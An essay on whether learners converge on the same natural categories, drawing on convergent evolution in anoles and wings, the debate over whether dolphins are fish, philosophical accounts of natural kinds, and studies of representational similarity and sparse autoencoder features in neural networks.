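Peoples who classify birds in the same way all have human eyes and brains, so we can't be sure that their agreement comes from the birds. Evolution seems to offer a way around this problem, because it involves no observer. Natural selection works somewhat like a search, in which new variants keep arising and those that leave more offspring become common. The twig-dwelling anoles of Jamaica and Cuba evolved their short legs separately, and neither needed a concept of a twig to do so. If separate searches end in the same form, the explanation presumably lies in the twigs rather than in how anyone sees them.

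Pigot concludes from the bird measurements that if we could "re-run the tape of life", evolution would again produce organisms very like today's. The image comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that chance events would make evolution turn out differently each time.

Losos thinks the anoles count against Gould. In a comment on Losos's article, Kevin de Queiroz, who worked on the 1998 study, was less sure, because Gould had denied that vertebrates or human intelligence would evolve again, but he had not denied that broader kinds would, such as organisms that make their own food. Luke Mahler replied that Gould had also applied his argument to much more recent events, including the evolution of mammals and predatory birds, and would probably have expected the islands' lizards to match less well than they do.

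De Queiroz's point matters for natural abstractions because the broadest categories recur most easily but often support the fewest predictions. Many distantly related animals swim, but knowing that an animal swims tells us little about its anatomy. Knowing that a lizard is a twig anole helps predict its legs, its tail and how it moves, but this category recurs only among anoles. The best evidence for the hypothesis would be a category that recurred across very different lineages and still supported many predictions. "Tree" may come closest, at least within plants.

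The argument from repeated evolution still depends partly on the observer, because someone has to decide that two forms are the same. The anoles look more alike in the proportions that Mahler measured than in Feiner's 132 features. Statistical tests can show that a match is closer than chance would produce, but only for the traits that a biologist chose to measure.

A form that keeps evolving is evidence that certain traits go together in the world, but a learner will develop a concept of that form only if it needs to predict those traits. A bee that visits both apple trees and strawberry plants might have no use for the difference between a tree and a herb, since apple and strawberry flowers offer much the same food.

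A form also doesn't have to evolve many times to be a useful category. Eukaryote Writes Blog asks why so few plants evolve into grasses, which are simple and very successful. Most grass-like plants belong to a single group, yet "grass" is as familiar a category as "tree". So while evolving many times can strengthen the case that a form is a natural category, evolving only a few times does little to weaken it.

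### How independent are the repeats?

Thirty-eight woody lineages are weaker evidence for a natural category if they share a recent ancestor. Such lineages begin with similar bodies and similar ways of growing, which may be why they arrive at the same form. Ord (2012) therefore predicts that, if history has a strong influence, convergent evolution should become less likely as species become more distantly related.

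Some evidence fits the prediction. Losos concluded in 2010 that whole sets of species rarely evolve in parallel, and that when they do, they are usually close relatives on islands or in lakes of the same region. Even then the match can be loose. The cichlid fishes of Africa's three great lakes have evolved similar sets of types, but *Morphological Diversity and the Roles of Contingency, Chance and Determinism* (Young, Snoeks and Seehausen, 2009) compared the shapes of fish from all three lakes and did not find that they had converged. *Evolution of the locomotor skeleton in Anolis lizards* (Feiner, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) found that the limbs of anoles and the bones that support them had evolved together in a fundamentally different way on the islands than in the original mainland group.

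Shared development could produce similar lizards directly, because bone responds to stress as it grows. Young lizards that climb on twigs might develop the bones of twig anoles on every island, before natural selection had any effect. In their 2020 study, Feiner and colleagues raised 116 male lizards of two species on either broad or narrow surfaces. The surfaces changed the lizards' skeletons, but not in the direction in which the corresponding types had evolved. The angle between the two directions was 81° for one species and 106° for the other, close to the 90° expected of unrelated changes. This rules out this explanation for the anoles' resemblance, at least for these two types. Feiner and colleagues think the anoles may still share genes that make some skeletons easier to evolve than others.

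Wing shape is better evidence that a form can recur without a shared starting point. *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform* found only a weak phylogenetic signal in the outlines of birds' wings, meaning that related birds' wings were only slightly more alike than those of birds paired at random. It attributes the similarities between distant relatives to the demands of flight. An earlier analysis found a strong signal. The results may differ because the analyses used different sets of species, one about ten times the size of the other.

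Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hummingbird and Hawkmoth Wing Shape*, report that hummingbirds and hawkmoths independently evolved wings with similar outlines. The common ancestor of birds and moths lived more than 500 million years ago and had no wings, so neither lineage could have inherited the shape or regained a lost ancestral wing. Both animals can hover in front of a flower while they feed. A learner who knew only hummingbirds could make a good guess about how a hawkmoth flies from the shape of its wings, but would be wrong to expect bones in them.

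## Is one classification more natural than the others?

Knowing that an animal has wings shaped like a hummingbird's helps predict how it flies, and knowing that it is a bird helps predict what its wings are made of. It is less clear which category, if either, is more natural. Writers on LessWrong and related blogs have argued about this for years, mainly by asking whether a dolphin is a fish, and philosophers of biology have argued about it for much longer.

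### The dolphin dispute

In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends calling whales fish. He imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that a whale's genes and tiny hairs make it a *behemah* (Hebrew for a land animal) rather than a *dag* (fish). Solomon only wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil. The Ministry of Dag has ships and the Ministry of Behemah has hunters on horseback, so he counts whales as *dag*. Alexander thinks Solomon would be wrong to believe that whales are as closely related to herring as salmon are, but sees nothing wrong with having a word for finned sea creatures.

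Alexander compares categories to national borders, which can serve their purpose badly but can't be false. A category containing herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid because nobody has a use for it. Most fish have all the typical features of fish, and most mammals have all the typical features of mammals, so nobody needs to argue about them. Biologists settled the awkward cases by decree, using ancestry as the tie-breaker, but Solomon could have chosen habitat instead.

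Dupré's *Are Whales Fish?* mentions a New York case that raised much the same question. The jury had to decide whether a tax on fish oil applied to whale oil, and in 1818 it decided that the tax did apply.

Zack Davis, a programmer, has written several replies to Alexander's view. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) accepts that ancient sailors had a good reason to use one word for dolphins and salmon. But people also use categories to predict things they haven't seen. Someone who hears that dolphins live in water can correctly guess that they have fins, but would be wrong to guess that they lay eggs, as 97% of known fish species do.

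Davis uses job titles to show how a category can get worse without anyone saying anything false. Suppose two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and an impressive one. An applicant can then infer the pay from the title, which provides about 0.92 bits of information. If employers give impressive titles to half of the low-paid workers, the title provides only about 0.25 bits. The change may please those workers, but it makes titles much less useful for predicting pay.

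Davis makes the case for ancestry most fully in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021). The argument has four steps:

1. A good category lets people predict many things about its members that its definition doesn't mention.
2. An animal's genome influences all its other features, and relatives have similar genomes, so relatives tend to be alike in a great many ways.
3. Living in the sea makes distant relatives alike in fewer ways, such as having fins and a streamlined shape.
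4. A category based on ancestry therefore supports more predictions than one based on habitat, so it makes more sense to group dolphins with mammals than with fish.

Davis adds in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021) that classifying by descent has a practical advantage. People need to know they mean the same thing by a word, and descent is a simpler test of membership than a long list of rough similarities.

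The third step seems right for dolphins, which have warm blood, lungs, milk and eyelids like other mammals. The appeal to the genome is a good argument for having the category "dolphin", but it doesn't favour "mammal" over "sea creature". Davis draws a diagram in which dolphin DNA causes both the blowhole and the flippers. The DNA therefore mediates between them, and someone who already knows that an animal is a dolphin learns nothing about its blowhole by looking at its flippers. But dolphin DNA is responsible for the flippers as well as the milk, and "mammal" and "sea creature" each summarise only part of what it does. Someone who knows only an animal's lineage can still use one body measurement to predict another, as in the toy world of two lineages and two habitats.

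Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued in a Twitter thread in June 2021 that dolphins are fish on either of two definitions. If "fish" means every descendant of the last common ancestor of all the obvious fish, it includes dolphins, along with frogs and people. If it refers to features that matter in everyday life, it means swimming creatures, which also include dolphins. Soares later described the thread as partly a joke and largely accepted Davis's counterarguments, but still thought that adaptations to life in the sea form a real cluster, and that the usual meaning of "fish" is awkward because it groups lungfish with lampreys and leaves out sea turtles.

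A commenter added that the usual list of fish also reflects evolutionary relationships poorly. By the commenter's estimates, guppies last shared an ancestor with dolphins about 435 million years ago and with sharks about 473 million years ago. A list that excludes animals too distantly related to guppies should therefore exclude sharks before dolphins.

Davis replies that a useful category doesn't have to be a clade, and that land vertebrates changed so much when they adapted to land that people have a good reason to leave them out of "fish". What remains is still a connected part of the family tree, whereas a group of fish and dolphins is not, because the branch from early fish to dolphins passes through land mammals that the group excludes. This answers the commenter's objection about sharks, but it means ancestry alone doesn't determine the categories. Davis accepts this, and says that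 a family tree of alien species labelled only with names and dates wouldn't show where to draw the boundaries.

Alexander tested the argument with a thought experiment. Suppose whales now resemble land mammals in 85% of ways and fish in 15%, but after another billion years in the sea the figures are 1% and 99%. Alexander asked whether Davis would still insist on classifying them by ancestry. Davis said no, because categories should give useful information, and people should classify whales in whichever way best helps them make the predictions and decisions they need to make.

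That is a large concession, because it gives ancestry priority only where ancestry predicts more. The choice still isn't arbitrary today. Another commenter pointed out that, on Alexander's own figures for present-day whales, someone who guessed an unfamiliar trait by treating whales as mammals would be right more than five times as often as someone who treated them as fish.

### Counting similarities

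Alexander made up the 85% and 15%, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real figures. Davis illustrates the comparison with three imaginary objects with ten features each.

| Object | Value of features 1 to 3 | Value of features 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 2 |
| w | 3 | 0 |

Object u matches v on three features and w on seven. Davis thinks that a rich language would have a word for each pair, but that people would probably talk about u and w together more often. This prediction assumes that every feature matters equally. If someone cares 2.5 times as much about each of the three features u shares with v as about each of the others, the match between u and v scores 7.5 and the match between u and w scores only 7.

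In a separate exchange with Davis about trees, a commenter argued that any claim about the efficiency of categories has this problem. To find which categories make communication most efficient, we need a measure over the space of possible concepts, a rule for how much each part of that space counts. If we allow approximate messages, we also need to know how bad each kind of mistake is. These rules aren't found in nature, so people have to choose them, and botanists and cooks sensibly choose differently. For example, a botanist counts a corn kernel as a fruit, but a cook doesn't. The commenter later agreed that Davis had never claimed that one boundary was best for every purpose.

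Watanabe's theorem implies some such choice is unavoidable. Davis hoped the choice might not matter, just as changing the base of a logarithm changes the units of information but not which message contains more. Showing this would take a theorem, which Davis didn't have. Wentworth suggested finding features by looking for summaries that make the raw observations independent of one another, then looking for summaries of those summaries. This gives a learner a reason to prefer some features to others, but the toy world shows that the result can still depend on how the learner divides up the observations.

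### Inferences and their causes

In 1940, the botanist John Gilmour had proposed a standard similar to Davis's. He held that a classification is more natural the more inferences it supports. Dividing plants into botanical families serves many purposes, so it is more natural than dividing them into poisonous and harmless ones, which serves one purpose well. This standard is attractive because it requires no hidden essences and makes naturalness a matter of degree, so "mammal" can be more natural than "sea creature" without "sea creature" being a mistake.

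Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a category that is more than an arbitrary grouping. In *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, Valero defends a view close to Gilmour's, in which a kind is natural to the degree that people can extend what they learn about some members to the rest. Most theories of natural kinds require more than this. Valero's view and Gilmour's both need a way to count inferences, which is also the problem with Davis's table. An anatomist could list a hundred facts about the dolphin's skull that follow from its being a mammal, but a fisherman might have no use for any of them.

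Richard Boyd tries to explain why the inferences work. In his view, many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some cause keeps together. No single property is essential, so a dog with three legs is still a dog. Robins continue to resemble one another because they interbreed, grow in similar ways and face similar dangers, so someone who has studied a few robins can make reliable predictions about the next one.

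It is harder to find a cause that unites all fish and excludes everything else. Taylor points out that if the cause is the genes fish inherited from a common ancestor, land vertebrates should be included too, because they inherited genes from the same ancestor. A defender of Boyd could also require life in water. That would exclude cows but not dolphins, which share the ancestor and live in water. To exclude dolphins, the defender would have to require that an animal's ancestors never left the water, and it isn't obvious why a period on land should matter so much unless it changed the animals in ways we already consider important.

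Paul Griffiths argued in the 1990s that even explanations by function depend on ancestry. When biologists say that a fin is for steering, they often mean that it spread among the animal's ancestors because it helped them steer. That claim is about one lineage, so a similar fin in another lineage needs its own explanation. Dolphins and tuna both swim by beating their tails, but the dolphin's tail moves up and down and the tuna's moves from side to side. Ancestry explains this difference where shared function can't, because dolphins descend from land mammals, which bend their backs up and down when they run.

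Some explanations by function, however, are not about the past. An engineer can explain why a torpedo shape reduces drag without knowing whether it belongs to a dolphin, a tuna or a submarine. Griffiths's argument gives biologists a good reason to use clades when they ask how an animal came to have a part, but less reason when they ask what it does now.

Michael Devitt thinks that ancestry leaves something out as well. In 2008 he revived the idea that species and larger groups have essences that are at least partly inside the organisms, mostly in their genes, which most philosophers of biology thought Darwin had disproved. His main argument is that biologists need such essences to explain generalisations. Indian rhinoceroses have one horn and African rhinoceroses have two. Saying that they inherited their horns doesn't help much, because we can then ask why their ancestors had them. At some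 point the explanation has to include how the animals are built.

The usual objection is that genes vary within a species and change over time, so there may be no set of genes that all its members have and no other organism does. Devitt could allow the essence to be a loose cluster of genes, but then someone has to decide how much of the cluster an animal needs to belong to the species. Alaska's ABC bears are an awkward case because a small set of their genes match those of polar bears and most of the rest match those of brown bears.

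### Whose purposes count?

Dupré's conclusion, which he calls promiscuous realism, is more permissive. He holds that there are many legitimate ways to group organisms, that each can reflect real similarities, and that none is privileged. Biologists have no reason to group together all the plants that cooks call onions, but objective facts about those plants make them good in a stew. Even "whale" is an everyday category, because it leaves out dolphins and porpoises for being too small. Dupré suggests that we could have taught children that whales are "mammalian fish", so they would know that whales suckle their young and that "fish" is a loose term for animals that live in water.

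Dupré accepts that whales are no longer fish, but only because nearly all educated speakers now refuse to call them that. He thinks that if everyday categories keep moving towards scientific ones, this will show the power of science rather than a gradual discovery of the same reality. This is a useful warning against treating agreement as evidence when everyone has had the same schooling. But shared schooling can't be the whole explanation. Davis notes that Aristotle distinguished whales and dolphins from fish in the fourth century BC, long before anyone could have learned the distinction from evolutionary biology.

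Critics such as Marc Ereshefsky object that promiscuous realism could make almost any grouping legitimate, because people have so many interests. Taylor also judges classifications by people's interests. A school photographer may group children by height while the cook groups them by diet, and neither classification is better overall. But for Taylor, a classification fails if it doesn't serve its own purpose, or if a rival serves that purpose better. Astrologers' grouping of the sun and moon with the planets fails because it doesn't help predict anyone's personality.

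Taylor argues that by these standards we should drop the category "fish". A biologist tracing how a trait changed over time needs complete lineages, which clades provide and "fish" doesn't. Fish also live in too many different ways to have evolved under the same pressures. So "whales aren't fish" isn't a finding of biology, because "fish" isn't a biological category. Taylor thinks we should drop it from everyday classification too.

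This seems too quick, because Taylor considers only some of the uses biologists might have for "fish". Suppose a biologist wants to know which vertebrates will suffocate when a stretch of sea loses its oxygen. "Vertebrate" is too broad, since it includes seals and gulls. The ray-finned fishes, a clade Taylor could suggest instead, make up more than nine-tenths of fish species but exclude sharks, which would suffocate too. So "fish" is still the better category for this question.

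### Categorical bottlenecks

Laura Franklin-Hall, in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, tries to make natural kinds depend less on what any particular group of people wants. If natural kinds were simply the categories that served our purposes, then people whose only goal was to pick out three ceiling fans and a geranium would make those four objects a natural kind. Counting only scientific purposes rules out this example, but natural kinds would still depend on what scientists chose to study. Some features of the immune system vary widely within a species, and patterns of tooth wear can be more alike in two species that live together than in members of one species that live far apart. Scientists who studied only these traits might have little use for species.

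Franklin-Hall identifies natural kinds with categories that serve us well and would also serve "neighbouring agents", inquirers with somewhat different aims and abilities. A category has to serve most of these agents well, but it doesn't have to be the best one for each of them. Different purposes then lead to the same category.

Two features of the world make such bottlenecks possible. The first is that properties come in clusters. An anatomist and a geneticist may study different properties of cows, but if those properties belong to the same cluster, both will find it useful to distinguish cows from horses. The second is that some things play a part in many systems. Neurons occur in the nerve clusters of snails and the brains of seals, and help explain many kinds of behaviour, so scientists curious about quite different behaviour would probably still need the category "neuron".

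Franklin-Hall also considers a mistake relevant to the dolphin dispute. Someone might conclude that groups based on body shape are natural kinds because shape helps so much with problems about swimming and flying. A survey of everything else that we and our neighbours want to know might then show that groups based on evolution are more useful. Davis makes a similar argument, but counts the features that a category predicts, while Franklin-Hall considers the inquirers who would want it.

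We can connect the two with Davis's ten features. Suppose each inquirer cares about three features chosen at random, and pairs u with whichever object matches it on at least two of them. There are 120 ways to choose three features from ten, and 98 of them lead to pairing u with w, so about 82% of inquirers would share that category. But if half of the inquirers cared only about the first three features, the share would fall to about 41%. The objects are the same in both cases, so whether the category is a bottleneck depends on which inquirers we include.

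Franklin-Hall accepts that we decide how similar an inquirer must be to count as a neighbour. A very strict limit would make agreement easy and uninformative, while a very loose one might leave no bottlenecks. Franklin-Hall also takes for granted that some features are real and others are contrived, so the account doesn't explain why "gives milk" is a better feature than "has both a fin and milk, or neither".

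Franklin-Hall argues that scientists' interests help determine their categories, against the seemingly simpler view that the world contains natural kinds and scientists discover them. If early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have classified elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. If natural kinds had nothing to do with our interests, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our categories to match them. A supporter of the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that the match is no coincidence if a wide range of interests lead to the same categories. That reply needs evidence because it is a claim about how learners behave.

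### Bottlenecks and natural abstractions

Franklin-Hall's account is closer to the natural abstraction hypothesis than the others are, because it makes agreement between different inquirers the mark of a natural kind. The account and the hypothesis still differ in several ways.

| | Categorical bottlenecks | Natural abstraction hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | A definition of natural kinds | A prediction about learners |
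| Which learners | Inquirers fairly similar to us | A wide range, not yet precisely defined |
| What they share | Categories that would serve most of them well | Concepts that they would come to use |
| Why they agree | Properties cluster, and some kinds matter in many systems | Only a small summary of most systems matters far away |
| If they didn't agree | There would be no natural kinds | The hypothesis would be false |

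The two explanations of agreement are similar. Clustering resembles redundancy, because one property of an animal can reveal which cluster it belongs to. A kind that matters in many systems resembles information that matters far away. But Franklin-Hall's account doesn't require anything like mediation. "Tree" could serve most inquirers well even though two firs have much in common that their being trees doesn't explain. So a bottleneck need not be a natural latent. Conversely, two obscure stretches of DNA might have a natural latent that hardly any inquirer has a reason to look for.

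Franklin-Hall imagines two scientists very unlike us. One wants to know every detail and gives each individual its own category, while the other cares only about the broadest patterns. Both could succeed by their own standards. According to Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, if the first scientist's records explain everything that the observations have in common, they are enough to work out any natural latent over those observations. The second scientist's broad categories may leave out too much for the theorem to apply.

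Franklin-Hall can exclude both scientists for being too different from us. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis can't do this as freely, because the hypothesis becomes less interesting with each learner they exclude. They could argue that limited memory would stop real learners from behaving like the first scientist. But they would also have to explain why few real learners would behave like the second, who needs even less memory than we do.

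The two views also differ over what makes a category natural. Wentworth thinks the environment determines which abstractions are natural, whatever learners need. Franklin-Hall thinks the natural kinds depend partly on us, since we choose the standard and the range of inquirers. Agreement among many learners wouldn't show which view is right, because both could explain the agreement.

### One best scheme or a limited stock?

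Hardly anyone in the dolphin dispute believes there is one best scheme. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* explicitly denies it. Davis says that a category has to capture some statistical structure in the world, but that there can be more than one such structure, and that dolphins cluster with mammals on some features and with water-dwelling animals on others. Franklin-Hall does describe inquirers as agreeing on a single set of categories, but the definition seems to allow that set to include both "mammal" and "predator". Defending one best scheme would require justifying a single way of weighing every feature and purpose, and none of these writers has done so.

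All of this is compatible with the claim that there are a limited number of good schemes. There are 52 ways to sort five animals into groups, and the four schemes for the dolphin, tuna, shark, cow and penguin used four of them. With ten animals there are 115,975 ways. If learners with many different purposes kept returning to the same few dozen, the number of good schemes would be small compared with the number of possible ones, even if no scheme was best. The claim would be false if almost every new purpose produced a new scheme.

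There must also be gaps between natural concepts. A comment on Davis's *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) explains that if no other natural concept is almost the same as "tree", two people can be fairly confident that they mean the same thing after seeing only a few examples. A sceptic of Wentworth's claim compared choosing categories to reducing a picture of a dog to 100 colours. The best colours change slightly depending on how one measures the error, and the best categories might too.

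Whether changing the weights shifts a classification gradually or all at once probably depends on the organisms. In Davis's example, u stays with w until each of the first three features counts more than 7/3 times as much as each of the others, and then it moves directly to v. Animals with large gaps between them should behave similarly, so changing the weights would either leave the dolphin where it is or move it to another group. Plants that range continuously from bushes to trees have no such gaps, so each small change in the weights could move the boundary slightly.

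## Do neural networks form the same representations?

Neural networks are another kind of learner whose concepts we can compare. They have neither human eyes nor human brains, and researchers can control what they learn from. A trained network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often hundreds or thousands long. Inputs that the network treats as similar have similar lists.

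Researchers compare two networks' representations by giving both networks the same items and measuring how closely the relations among the items match. They call this representational similarity. Comparing the networks' lists entry by entry wouldn't work, because the lists may have different lengths and the tenth number in one has no special connection with the tenth number in the other. The method is like comparing how two people have sorted a set of bird specimens without asking what they call the groups.

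### Counting shared neighbours

Suppose the three animals nearest to "dolphin" are the porpoise, the orca and the seal in one network, and the porpoise, the orca and the shark in another. The networks share two of the three neighbours, so the overlap is 2/3. A researcher repeats this for every item and averages the overlaps.

Even unrelated networks will share some neighbours by chance. If an item has *k* neighbours in each network, out of *N* items in total, each of its neighbours in the first network has a *k*/(*N* − 1) chance of also being its neighbour in the second, so the expected overlap is *k*/(*N* − 1). For 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, that is about 1%. If the dolphin example involved only seven animals, the overlap expected by chance would be 3/6, so a score of 2/3 would be very little evidence that the networks are similar.

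This measure ignores distances. One network might place the porpoise at a distance of 1 from the dolphin and the cow at 2, while another places them at 1 and 20. The dolphin's nearest neighbour is the same in both, but the arrangements are quite different. Global measures account for distances by comparing the similarities between all pairs of items. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which also has a maximum of 1.

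### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different tasks are approaching a single statistical model of reality. The proposal resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis but concerns whole embeddings instead of individual concepts.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weaker ones did. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented as similar.

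The scores were low, however, reaching only 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that score, two models share on average about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

They also gave a mathematical argument for expecting agreement. One common way to train a network is to have it distinguish things that occur close together from things paired at random. For an ideal learner of this kind, the similarity between two things *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant,

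log [ P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ].

If dolphins appear in 2% of scenes, waves in 10% and both together in 1%, the ratio inside the brackets is 0.01/0.002, or 5. If a second learner observes the same scenes through a different sensor that gives each thing its own signal, all the frequencies stay the same, so the second learner arrives at the same similarities.

The argument requires sensors that lose no information, but the black-and-white camera loses colour, and a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and found that more detailed captions raised the scores.

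They also tested the idea on colours, building one embedding from the colours that occur together in images and others from text. All of them roughly reproduced the similarities that people perceive. This suggests that people may agree about colours partly because of which colours occur together in the world. But people wrote the text, and engineers design cameras to suit human eyes, so human vision could have influenced both results.

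### Correcting for the size of the networks

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. One reason is that global measures give unrelated embeddings a positive score when each embedding is a long list of numbers and few items are compared. Another is that networks compute an embedding at each of many layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 possible pairs of layers between them. If each pair had a 1% chance of an impressive score by luck, we would expect seven or eight such scores.

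Since better networks also tend to be larger, both effects could make similarity appear to rise with ability. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of these results exceeded. For example, if that score were 0.30, an original score of 0.40 would become (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

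The table shows how closely similarity followed the ability of the language models across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model.

| Measure | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (global) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in global similarity largely disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remained. The networks' representations still matched on which items are near each other, but not on exactly how near they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks come to share only local neighbourhoods.

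*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that uses them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. The researchers joined all 1,024 items into a tree with the smallest possible total length for each network, which takes 1,023 links, and counted the links that the two trees shared. By chance, two trees would share about 0.2% of their links.

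All 204 pairs overlapped more than expected by chance after the same correction, and overlap generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that networks represent the same items as related on both local and global scales, and differ mainly in the distances between them.

The shortest tree may reflect less global structure than it seems to. It always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. So it is not very surprising that the tree scores followed the neighbour scores almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

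You et al. also tested whether distances matched, giving less credit for a shared neighbour the more its distance differed between the two networks. If *r* is the ratio of the two distances, the credit is e^(−|log *r*|/τ), where a smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| τ | Credit if the distances differ by 10% | Local score, compared with ignoring distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39% |
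| 0.01 | less than 0.01% | 6% |

The observed scores are roughly what we would expect if the distances typically differed by about a tenth. Differences this small could reflect good agreement, or they could mean that most distances in these embeddings are nearly the same. Larger models lost their advantage over smaller ones as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the size of the scores.

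### How fine is the agreement?

Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1%. In a collection that small, the pictures nearest to one of a dolphin might show almost any sea animal. In a collection of millions, the ten nearest would probably all show dolphins, and two networks would have to agree about which dolphins were most alike to have the same neighbours.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With more items available, the vision model and the language model each found closer matches, but not the same ones. For a picture of a car, for example, a vision model might find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption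 that names the same make. When they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement stayed about the same at every collection size.

Two networks could match the original scores by agreeing only on which category each item belongs to. Suppose both sort 1,024 items into the same 16 categories of 64, but arrange the items within each category in unrelated ways. In each network, an item's ten nearest neighbours all come from the other 63 members of its category, so the two sets of neighbours overlap by 10/63 on average, or about 0.16, which is as high as the scores that Huh and colleagues reported.

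With 15 million items, the same 16 categories would give an overlap of only about 0.00001. Real networks scored far higher, but Koepke and colleagues found that most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently. The higher scores therefore may not mean that the networks also share much finer categories.

Missing information explains only part of the disagreement between vision and language models. When Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for a collection of labelled photographs, agreement improved, but it levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Even then, vision and language models agreed about the overall order of distances only 51–58% as well as two vision models did.

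They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models did not continue the trend of better language models agreeing more with vision models. The trend partly continued on tests of text prediction and common sense. The vision models in this comparison were not also improving, which may have limited how far agreement could rise.

These results count against the claim that all networks are approaching one representation. They are less of a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns small summaries and doesn't require learners to agree about every detail. A mouse and an owl could both have the concept of a cat without agreeing about which two cats are most alike.

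### Objectives and training data

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that an embedding depends on the items being tested as well as on the network. Two networks might represent raccoons similarly but sunflowers differently. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, therefore compared 64 vision models on 23 collections of images. Pairs of models that were more alike than other pairs on one collection were usually more alike on another too, with an average correlation of 0.76.

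The consistency of this pattern depended mainly on the training objective, the task a network learns to do. Some models learned to predict labels people had given to pictures, some learned to match pictures with captions, and others learned from pictures alone, for example by filling in hidden parts. The models trained on pictures alone gave the most consistent results across collections, and those trained on labels gave the least consistent. The models trained on captions were the most similar to one another. Architecture, the way a network's parts are connected, made little difference.

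Objectives are perhaps the closest thing these networks have to the purposes of landscapers and fishermen, so the result fits the evidence from people. But Ciernik and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of objectives from that of data, because only the models trained on captions had used the largest datasets. They also found that, on some varied collections of images, many pairs of models performed equally well despite having quite different embeddings.

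*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies a network simple enough to analyse exactly. Two such networks can learn perfectly matching representations, even though most of the solutions that fit the data best would not match. In this case, the match can't be explained by the data alone and must depend partly on which solution training reaches.

Scientific models give clearer evidence about data. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took chemical formulas written as text, and others took the positions of atoms. Despite these different inputs, the models represented small molecules in somewhat similar ways. Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately had representations more similar to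 those of the best model.

When the materials resembled those used in training, models trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same architecture. With unfamiliar molecules, architecture mattered more. Nearly all the models did badly on these molecules, and their embeddings contained almost the same incomplete information. Two people who know nothing about beetles might likewise both sort them by size. Agreement is therefore better evidence of natural abstractions when the learners can make accurate predictions about what they are sorting.

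### Analysing one network twice

Neighbour scores don't identify the individual concepts a network uses. To look for these, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each embedding from a few entries in a long list of "features". One feature might respond to percentage signs, and another to words like "often" and "sometimes". Features resemble categories more than distances do, because each feature is active for some inputs and inactive for the rest.

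In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the features' directions were within about 46 degrees of each other. Only 30% of the features were shared for the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. For Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of eight others. Many unmatched features still had a clear meaning.

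This weakens the hope that researchers can extract a single list of concepts from a network. It doesn't show that different language models have different concepts, because the autoencoders in each comparison all analysed the same model.

Later work suggests that the differences are partly superficial. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. The figure may be higher than in the earlier work because the list of features was shorter and the test for a match was less strict.

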